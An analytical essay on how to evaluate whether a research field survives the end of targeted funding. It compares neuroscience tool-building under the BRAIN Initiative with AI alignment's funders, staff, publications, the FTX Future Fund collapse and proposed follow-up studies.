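Citations are a poor way to count users. Reviews cite a tool without using it, and once a tool becomes routine, many users stop citing the paper that introduced it. Searching the full text of papers for the tool's name and reading a sample works better. If 1,000 papers mention a probe and 60 of a random 100 used it, about 600 of the 1,000 did, with a margin of error of roughly 100 either way. The evaluator then groups those papers by laboratory, so that a laboratory with many papers counts as one user.

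Many of those laboratories may be using the tool with BRAIN money. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN re-issues funding opportunities to investigate neural circuit function at cellular resolution* describes calls that emphasise using methods the initiative developed. The initiative has also offered grants for getting tools into ordinary laboratories, worth $10 million in total according to Grantable's federal grant listing, *BRAIN Initiative*.

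The number of users who don't depend on the programme is more informative than the total. Of 400 laboratories that use a microscope during a programme, 130 might have its grants and another 30 might be the builders or their collaborators, which leaves 240 independent users. If 420 laboratories use it five years after the money ends and 390 of them have no link to the programme, total use has grown by 5 percent but independent use has grown by about 60 percent. Some of the 130 may have switched to other grants, which is also a good sign that the tool will last.

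Software needs different evidence because a program can have thousands of users and still depend on one postdoc, and it may stop working when operating systems or the libraries it relies on change. The evaluator should count the people who made substantial changes in the past year, find out who pays them, and measure how long users wait for someone to fix a serious bug. A project's "truck factor" is the smallest number of people whose departure would leave no one able to maintain it. Even a widely used package is in trouble if its truck factor is 1 and that person's grant ends in six months.

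Companies can take over manufacturing and repair from a tool's inventors. The Belgian research centre imec makes Neuropixels probes, and SpiNNcloud Systems, a company in Dresden, sells computers that use a later version of the SpiNNaker design. Some commercial demand still comes from targeted funding. In 2017 the microscope maker Inscopix advertised a system for recording and stimulating neurons in moving mice as a way to meet the aims of a BRAIN funding call. An evaluator should ask suppliers, in confidence if necessary, what share of their customers had targeted grants and whether sales fell after 2024.

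Use in medicine is a more demanding test, because a hospital has to keep maintaining a device inside a patient. Montojo, the president of the Dana Foundation, which has long supported the initiative, describes a small pilot study of people with severe post-traumatic stress disorder. Nanthia Suthana and colleagues found brain activity associated with fear and traumatic memories, then programmed implanted devices to respond to it with stimulation. The application is promising, but a small study led by a BRAIN-funded scientist is not yet evidence of independent use.

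### Why a tool can spread while its builders dwindle

Once engineers settle a tool's design, a factory or software repository can supply it to any number of laboratories without more designers. Users learn from colleagues, courses and manuals, and they can buy the tool with grants for research on memory or epilepsy. Reviewers of those grants want findings about the brain, so they are less likely to pay for redesigning an electrode or rewriting old code. A change in the programme therefore leaves the builders without support but hardly affects users at first.

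If 200 laboratories use a tool and their number grows by 10 percent a year, about 430 will use it after eight years. If 60 people build such tools and their number falls by 10 percent a year, about 26 will remain after the same period. The ratio of user laboratories to builders will have risen from about 3 to nearly 17. Counting only users would make the programme look healthy, even though the group able to make the next tool would have shrunk by more than half.

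This matters because the existing tools are not good enough. They still record from only a tiny fraction of the neurons in a human brain, and Miller complained that the cuts had stopped work on the next step. Widespread use of these tools is mostly evidence of what earlier builders achieved. Evidence that the field can still build tools has to come from new ones, particularly those made by people who started building after the funding fell or by groups that never had a BRAIN grant.

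The disappearance of a tool can make a field look weaker than it is. In a healthy area of engineering, laboratories normally abandon a probe when a better one replaces it. An evaluator should therefore follow a class of tools, such as devices that record from many neurons at once, instead of a single product. If 100 laboratories stop using the old probe and 150 start using its successor, use of the class has grown. If the successor came from a company that hired former grantees, those builders have moved into industry, but they would appear to have left research in a study based only on papers.

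Tool-building could also survive with other funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute and the Allen Institute employ their own tool-builders, and Montojo describes more than a decade of partnership between the initiative and private foundations, first the Kavli Foundation and then Dana. An evaluator would need to know how much of this money goes to building instruments rather than using them, because only money for building them replaces what BRAIN has cut.

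### When the data will be ready

Most BRAIN papers published up to 2026 probably came from grants made when the budget was rising. Given the usual publication lag, the 2024 cut should begin to affect papers in 2026 and 2027. Five-year grants from 2023 will keep producing results beyond 2028. If Congress doesn't replace the Cures Act money, that loss should affect papers from about 2029.

Payrolls will change sooner, so the evaluator could start now with laboratories that held one BRAIN grant and no other major support, which Tham's results suggest are the most exposed to a loss of funding. The evaluator should compare them with neuroscience laboratories of similar size that had no BRAIN money, because the fall in new NIH grants in 2025 affected the whole discipline.

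Use of the tools will take longest to judge. Laboratories keep equipment for years, so a probe or microscope bought in 2023 may still appear in papers in 2030 even if nobody can replace it. Better measures will be orders for replacement parts, the number of first-time users, and software releases after the original developers' grants expire.

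## Whether AI alignment has become self-sustaining

The BRAIN Initiative's budget is well below its 2023 peak, but funding for AI alignment is growing faster each year. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to pass $1 billion in 2026 (*We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, 2026). Since this funding has not ended, an evaluator can only infer whether the field would survive without it, based on who pays researchers now and what happened when some of the money disappeared.

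### Where alignment ends and AI safety begins

Core alignment research includes work on training models to do what people intend, supervising systems whose work people can't easily check, and understanding systems that might pursue goals of their own. AI safety is a wider category that also includes interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), protection against misuse, tests for dangerous abilities, and policy.

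The measured size of the alignment field depends heavily on how broadly an evaluator defines it. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. It tested whether safety research addresses harm to Black communities and found that no safety abstract named them. Its breakdown by subject also lets an evaluator count alignment papers under several definitions. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) searched twelve conferences using a broader definition of safety, which also covers models' robustness and explanations of their decisions.

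| What counts as the field | Papers, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|
| Alignment training, oversight, theory, deception by models and ways of controlling them (Silva) | 567 |
| The same, plus interpretability (Silva) | 1,328 |
| All AI safety (Silva) | 2,182 |
| Safety papers, including those that mix safety and ethics (Roytburg and Miller) | 3,483 |

The widest count is six times the narrowest. The real gap is probably larger, because Roytburg and Miller did not have the 2025 proceedings of two of the biggest conferences, though they included workshop papers that Silva left out. Silva's labels are also uncertain for borderline papers. When a second language model judged whether safety or ethics was central enough to keep each paper, it agreed with the original decision 85 percent of the time. Most papers were kept, so chance explains much of that agreement (Cohen's kappa was 0.46).

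Almost all figures for money and people cover AI safety as a whole, so they overstate the size of alignment proper.

### Who pays

The next table gives estimates as of 1 November, in millions of dollars, from Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Manifund runs a website where people raise money for AI safety projects, and is itself one of the smaller funders.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
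|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 |
| Astralis Foundation | Not given | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 |
| Five smaller funders | 17 | 53 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 |

On these figures, the effective number of funders was about 1.8 in 2025 and will be about 3.0 in 2026. Both numbers are too high because some of the money counted under different funders comes from the same source. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna provide most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round and planned to put about $5 million into the first round at Lightcone Commons. BlueDot Impact, one of the smaller funders, receives grants from Coefficient.

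Grouping the money by its source lowers the effective number for 2026 to about 2.8. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is also a guess, since it had published no list of these grants by November. Without that money, the effective number is about 2.2. Coefficient's share includes some money from other donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that the organization directed over $200 million from people other than Moskovitz and Tuna that year, across all its causes. A range of two to three is therefore reasonable for philanthropy.

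An earlier edition of *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) noted that AI's growing prominence had not yet brought in much money from newly persuaded donors. The OpenAI Foundation would be a large exception if its grants arrive, but its wealth consists mainly of a stake in an AI company. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, the foundation's wealth and the companies' funding for safety teams could shrink at the same time.

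Governments give out much smaller grants. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project has over £27 million, some of it from companies and foundations. AI Forge, a joint programme of two US agencies, offers university teams about $1.5 million each for one year. These figures exclude the researchers governments employ in their own institutes.

Companies' spending is the largest unknown. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years, but AI companies seldom publish what they spend on their own alignment staff. If three companies each spent $300 million a year, including them would raise the effective number of funders from 2.8 to 5.1. Whether alignment relies on one funder therefore depends mostly on whether company money counts.

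Dependence also varies between organisations. The research non-profit FAR.AI secured commitments of more than $30 million in 2025 from several funders, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). By contrast, Resolution, a new alignment laboratory led by Geoffrey Irving, is launching with a single $160 million grant from Coefficient.

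### People, papers and training

People in the field roughly estimate that AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical work, and about a fifth of those belonged to university groups, though such groups include students and people on short grants. The estimates leave out many academics and company researchers who work on alignment but don't belong to an organisation that calls itself an AI safety organisation.

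Counting authors gives a far larger number. Roytburg and Miller found 9,634 people whose conference papers were all on safety, but only 1,233 of them, or 13 percent, had written more than one. Many of the others may be machine learning researchers who worked on safety only once. But 59 percent of the safety papers Silva counted appeared in 2025, and many of their authors have not had time to write a second. It will take several years to tell which of the one-paper authors stay in the field.

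Roytburg and Miller found that, among authors with at least two papers, 73.5 percent of safety specialists' collaborations were with other safety specialists. Chance did not explain this result when they compared it with networks whose labels or links they had shuffled. Their original network is good evidence that safety researchers rarely work with ethicists, but it cannot show that safety researchers form a group separate from the rest of machine learning, because it contains only safety and ethics papers.

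Silva counted 34 safety papers in 2020, or 0.5 percent of accepted conference papers, and 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 percent. Over the whole period, 97 percent of the safety papers appeared at general machine learning and language conferences. This is encouraging because reviewers there do not work for the field's funders, but it also means that alignment has no large conference of its own whose decline an evaluator could read as a sign of trouble.

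Alignment degrees are hard to count because the American classification of degrees has a code for artificial intelligence but none for alignment. Most alignment researchers with doctorates earned them in computer science or a neighbouring subject. Training in alignment itself consists mainly of courses and fellowships, and the same philanthropists pay for much of it. BlueDot, which began as a training organisation, had made 1,276 grants by November 2026, nearly all of them that year. They totalled $9.15 million, an average of about $7,200 each.

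The results of such training are uncertain. Longterm Wiki's *Coefficient Giving*, a secondary summary, reports that 78 percent of alumni of MATS, a research training programme, work in alignment. It also puts Coefficient's AI safety spending in 2024 at about $50 million, less than a third of Coefficient's own figure for a category that includes security and field-building, so the summary's numbers need checking. Even if the 78 percent figure is right, most of those alumni entered a job market that philanthropic money was expanding.

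Nobody seems to have counted the alignment positions that universities fund from their own budgets. Data on how researchers label their work are easier to find. The number of Google Scholar profiles listing "AI governance" rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025, but AI governance is a neighbouring subject, and the label was becoming more useful for winning grants.

### Work that never reaches a journal

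Publication databases cover alignment badly. Researchers often publish on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where a long post may contain a complete experiment or proof. Companies keep some results to themselves or release them as reports on their own websites. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) had to extend its collection of safety papers with work from 35 laboratories and from other individual authors. The laboratories include companies such as Anthropic and non-profits such as Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

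Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting the same work twice. Those are good reasons in a study of conferences, but the omission would distort a study of survival, because independent researchers on small grants are among the people most likely to publish only on forums. If their grants lapse and they keep posting, a search of conference papers would make it look as if they had left the field.

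An evaluator should collect and read forum posts and company reports from a sample of researchers. Counting every post would be worse than counting none, because forums mix experiments with comments and announcements. One workable rule is to include a post only if it reports new results or arguments and someone else's paper or post builds on it.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The best natural test so far began in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt and its charitable Future Fund collapsed with it. The fund had launched that February and, according to its first public update (FTX Future Fund, 2022), made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million in roughly four months. Of these, 76 were for AI, totaling $20 million.

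Most of the AI grants were small, but a few were large. The fund gave $5 million to Ought, which was building a research assistant based on a language model, and $1.5 million for the mathematician Lionel Levine of Cornell University, his students and collaborators to work on alignment theory. More than 100 "regrantors", people whom the fund gave their own budgets, recommended 60 of the 76 AI grants. Across its programmes, the fund also made more than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 to university students, mainly for summer work on AI safety, so many of the people exposed to the collapse were at the start of their careers.

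According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, which draws on the New York Times, FTX's leaders made gifts, investments and promises totalling more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations. Anthropic received $500 million of this, and the others shared about $30 million.

Some grantees never got their money. A doctoral student at Cambridge told Reuters that he had to leave his programme in the philosophy of computer science, according to The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse*. Others had been paid but feared they would have to return the money, because American law lets a company reclaim payments made in the 90 days before it files for bankruptcy.

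The obvious replacement was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. In *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events*, it invited Future Fund grantees to apply for help if they had not received their grants or wanted to set the money aside for FTX's creditors.

But Open Philanthropy had itself paused most new grants for long-term causes, although it honoured existing commitments and still considered urgent requests. It lifted the pause by 30 January 2023. Coefficient Giving later described a period in which its available assets fell by half before recovering half of the loss, and said that the Future Fund had left "a sizable funding gap". Two of the field's large funders were therefore in difficulty at about the same time, which no one could have detected from the effective number of funders.

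Open Philanthropy eventually recommended $753,162 for career transitions by individual Future Fund grantees, and listed its grants to affected organisations separately. For comparison, the Future Fund's 119 grants of under $50,000, on all subjects, had totalled about $2 million. The Long-Term Future Fund, another source, specialised in small grants. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023, but most of that period fell before the collapse, so only part of the sum can have replaced lost money.

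No systematic follow-up of the 76 AI grants seems to exist. The limited evidence suggests that much of the replacement money came from the field's largest funder, which left alignment more dependent on it. The collapse therefore tested whether alignment could survive losing one large funder while a larger one stayed.

Paper counts show no drop from the loss of FTX's funding. With a publication lag of two to three years, a drop should have appeared in 2024 and 2025, but Silva's count of safety papers rose from 160 in 2023 to 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the surge of interest in AI probably hid any effect on output. If paper counts can't show the effect of suddenly losing a major funder, they are a poor guide to the effect of losing the largest one.

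### Smaller losses since then

Manifund reports that the Long-Term Future Fund made 100 to 200 grants a year through 2024 but only 20 in 2025, when its giving fell from $5–6 million a year to $1.2 million. The fund's parent organisation closed it in August 2026 and opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund.

BlueDot became a major source of small grants in the same year, so individuals may hardly have noticed the change of grantmaker. But in 2025 BlueDot received $25.6 million, more than a third of the $71 million it has raised, from Coefficient, the field's dominant funder. In September 2026 it also took over Coefficient's programme for people changing careers.

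Two other programmes have also shrunk. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies, set up a fund of more than $10 million in 2023. It announced its last grantees in December 2025 and now appears to be winding the fund down. The Future of Life Institute has paused its doctoral fellowship while it reconsiders the programme, and is not accepting applications in autumn 2026. The grantees are worth following because they lost company money, and the students because they lost support at the stage when people enter a field.

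None of these losses affected the whole field when money was scarce. Coefficient says there are more promising projects than people to work on them. In those conditions, a researcher who loses one grant can often find another, so surviving a small loss is only weak evidence that the field would survive a general one.

### Whether company jobs count

If every foundation stopped giving, large AI companies would presumably still employ people to make their models behave. On this view, alignment is already at least partly self-sustaining because customers pay for it. Published work gives the view some support. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), which divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, counted 438 academic and 255 corporate papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Companies produced 37 percent of these safety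 papers, compared with 29 percent of all the generative AI papers in the study.

The case against is that company research leaves out some of what the field needs. A self-sustaining field has to publish and train researchers as well as recruit them, and a company can stop publishing whenever its lawyers or managers prefer secrecy. Corporate safety papers in the same study mostly covered model testing and alignment, with little on policy or on risks that appear after release. If philanthropic funding ended, the surviving research would probably lean towards whatever makes products usable. Work on systems that deceive their developers might suffer, since its commercial value is less immediate. Silva found only 14 papers on that subject in six years of conferences, though companies may have done work on it that they haven't published.

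Researchers disagree about whether the work belongs in companies or universities. In interviews for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), some participants questioned the rigour and neutrality of industry research, and one argued that companies doing risky studies should behave more like universities. Another suspected that the safety community is prejudiced against universities because it thinks much of the good research has come from elsewhere. Participants also valued companies' access to data from large numbers of users, which few academics can match.

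Company jobs are good evidence that some alignment work would continue without targeted funding, but much weaker evidence that the field would. Most engineers also work in industry, but that isn't a sign that engineering is failing, because universities train them. Universities kept training biomedical engineers after the Whitaker Foundation closed. Alignment has no university training on that scale, so if it relied on company jobs alone, it would most likely be absorbed into product development.

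An evaluator can settle part of the dispute by tracking whether people leave AI companies to supervise students or start laboratories. If they do, the companies are helping to reproduce the field. Coefficient thinks that many potential founders of safety organisations work at leading AI companies, and its Project Tailwind offers them money to leave. Organisations started with that money won't be independent of Coefficient, so the evaluator should look for departures that Coefficient did not pay for.

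### Whether automated research makes headcounts obsolete

AI systems now do research tasks that used to require people. In Silva's paper, language models classified all 69,290 abstracts. One of the two authors then judged 131 test-sample labels on which a second model had disagreed with the first, and agreed with the study's label in 96 cases. A few years earlier, the classification would have needed a team of assistants, some of whom might have become co-authors.

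If this becomes common, headcounts will be a worse measure of how much research a field produces. Funders are also shifting money from people to computing. Coefficient encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets as well as higher salaries, and Nvidia's $250 million will go entirely to computing power.

When automation shrinks research teams, co-authorship links fall faster than headcounts. If a paper had two authors instead of four, its links would fall from six to one, or by 83 percent, even if the researchers cooperated as closely as before. An evaluator who saw the network thin out after a programme ended could easily blame the loss of funding instead.

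Headcounts still help measure whether a field will survive, because it needs people who choose problems, judge results and train successors. Research assistants learned to do this partly by performing tasks that AI models now perform. If laboratories stop hiring assistants, output may stay steady for years while fewer people learn to supervise research. Counting trainees would then be more useful than before, and counting papers less so.

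A laboratory with five researchers and a large computing grant may produce as much as one with ten researchers, but its output could fall faster when the grant ends if a single funder pays for both staff and computing. Evaluators should record who pays for computing as well as salaries. They should also compare alignment with other machine learning topics over the same years, because automation affects those too.

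### Ranking the indicators for alignment

While the funding continues, good indicators are those the funder cannot easily buy. The table ranks ten indicators by likelihood ratio. The percentages are judgements about how often each good result would appear during the funding, both in a self-sustaining field and in one that depends on its funder.

| Indicator | Self-sustaining field | Dependent field | Ratio |
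|---|---|---|---|
| Universities pay for alignment posts and refill them | 60% | 15% | 4.0 |
| Supervisors trained in the field train new doctoral students | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| Researchers keep the topic after a grant lapses | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| Researchers without the main funders' money publish steadily | 80% | 45% | 1.8 |
| Pairs of co-authors keep working together | 70% | 45% | 1.6 |
| Research centres stay on the topic | 75% | 50% | 1.5 |
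| Papers cite one another heavily | 85% | 70% | 1.2 |
| Researchers use the field's name | 90% | 75% | 1.2 |
| Paper counts rise | 95% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Workshops are full | 95% | 95% | 1.0 |

Two earlier fields suggest that the order is roughly right. An evaluator who relied on papers and labels would have judged nanotechnology more secure than biomedical engineering, although biomedical engineering had the posts and students. A comparison of only two fields supports the order but not the numbers.

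University posts come first because a university risks its own money when it commits to paying a salary for thirty years. But a department may hire a machine learning professor who only happens to study alignment, so the evaluator should count only posts whose advertisement mentioned alignment, or that the university has refilled with another alignment researcher.

By the table's figures, a shortage of such posts would lower the probability that the field is self-sustaining only from 50 to 32 percent. Alignment could conceivably sustain itself through non-profits and companies, as some people in the field would prefer.

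Second-generation doctoral students are almost as informative, but there are few of them yet. A student who started a doctorate in 2015, when substantial philanthropic funding began, probably finished around 2021, might have become a professor around 2024, and could graduate a first student around 2029. The evaluator should also check who pays the students, since a foundation can produce a second generation by funding fellowships.

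Topic retention after a lapsed grant is the most useful indicator for the next few years because it can be measured now. Papers published without the main funders' support can also be counted now, but they are a weaker indicator than they first seem. According to *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025), 53 percent of machine learning papers have no recorded funding. Universities or companies pay many of these papers' authors, and others may work for non-profits that rely on general grants from a foundation, so an alignment paper that names no funder may still depend on Coefficient.

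Funding acknowledgements can miss money that reaches authors through their employers, so an evaluator should also classify authors by who funds their employer. Suppose 30 of 100 alignment papers acknowledge funding from Coefficient and 70 don't. If 25 of those 70 come from organisations that get most of their income from Coefficient, only 45 papers are independent of it. The evaluator should then check whether those 45 papers' authors are recruiting.

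### A study of people who lost their grants

An evaluator can start with the individuals and small teams that the Future Fund funded to work on AI, using its public grant lists. The evaluator should divide them into those the fund still owed money in November 2022 and those it had already paid in full. The fully paid group is a good comparison because the same grantmakers chose both groups, although fear of having to return the money may have disrupted its work too.

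Two more comparison groups would help. The first is people who won similar grants from the Long-Term Future Fund in 2022, matched on career stage and grant size, although the fund's published reports omit 52 grantees who asked for privacy. The second is machine learning researchers of similar age and record who had no alignment grant. This group would show how many people would have taken up or left the topic during the AI boom without a grant.

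| Date | What to record |
|---|---|
| January 2020 to October 2022 | Earlier topics, employers and publications, including forum posts |
| November 2023 | Whether the person still works on alignment, and who pays |
| November 2025 | The same, plus papers, posts and company reports from the previous two years |
| November 2027 | The same, plus students or staff whom the person supervises |

The evaluator can reconstruct the first three rows from archived web pages and CVs, but should publish the plan first. Two coders who don't know which group a person belongs to should judge whether that person's work is on alignment, using the narrow definition first and the wide one as a check. The evaluator should report company employees separately so that readers on either side of that dispute can use the results.

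Thresholds should distinguish resilience from rescue:

- **Resilient:** in November 2027 the share of unpaid grantees still working on alignment is no more than 15 percentage points below the comparison groups, and at least half of those who remain get most of their income from sources other than Coefficient and organisations it mainly supports.
- **Rescued:** the share is equally close, but most of those who remain depend on Coefficient.
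- **Damaged:** the share is more than 15 points lower.

The study will be small, so it could detect a severe drop in retention but not a moderate one. With 60 people in the unpaid group, 150 in a comparison group, and retention of about 60 percent in each, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference would extend about 15 percentage points either way. Adding the Future of Life Institute's fellows and the Frontier Model Forum's grantees would narrow the interval, if the evaluator dates each group's loss of funding separately.

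A second study should follow the whole field, beginning before anything happens to its largest funder. Each year the evaluator would count how many people enter alignment, how many leave, and how many of the entrants Coefficient pays, directly or through its grantees. Suppose there are 600 technical researchers, and each year 60 leave and 150 join, 100 of them on Coefficient's money. Without that money, the other 50 entrants would not quite replace the people leaving, and if a tenth of researchers continued to leave each year, the field would shrink towards 500.

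That calculation is too pessimistic if some of the 100 would have found other support, and too optimistic if the other 50 learned the subject on courses that Coefficient pays for. A reasonable rule is to call the field provisionally self-sustaining if independent entrants match leavers for three years in a row, and to repeat the test if Coefficient's inflation-adjusted spending on AI falls below half its peak. The evaluator should then measure the field again three and eight years after the money runs out.
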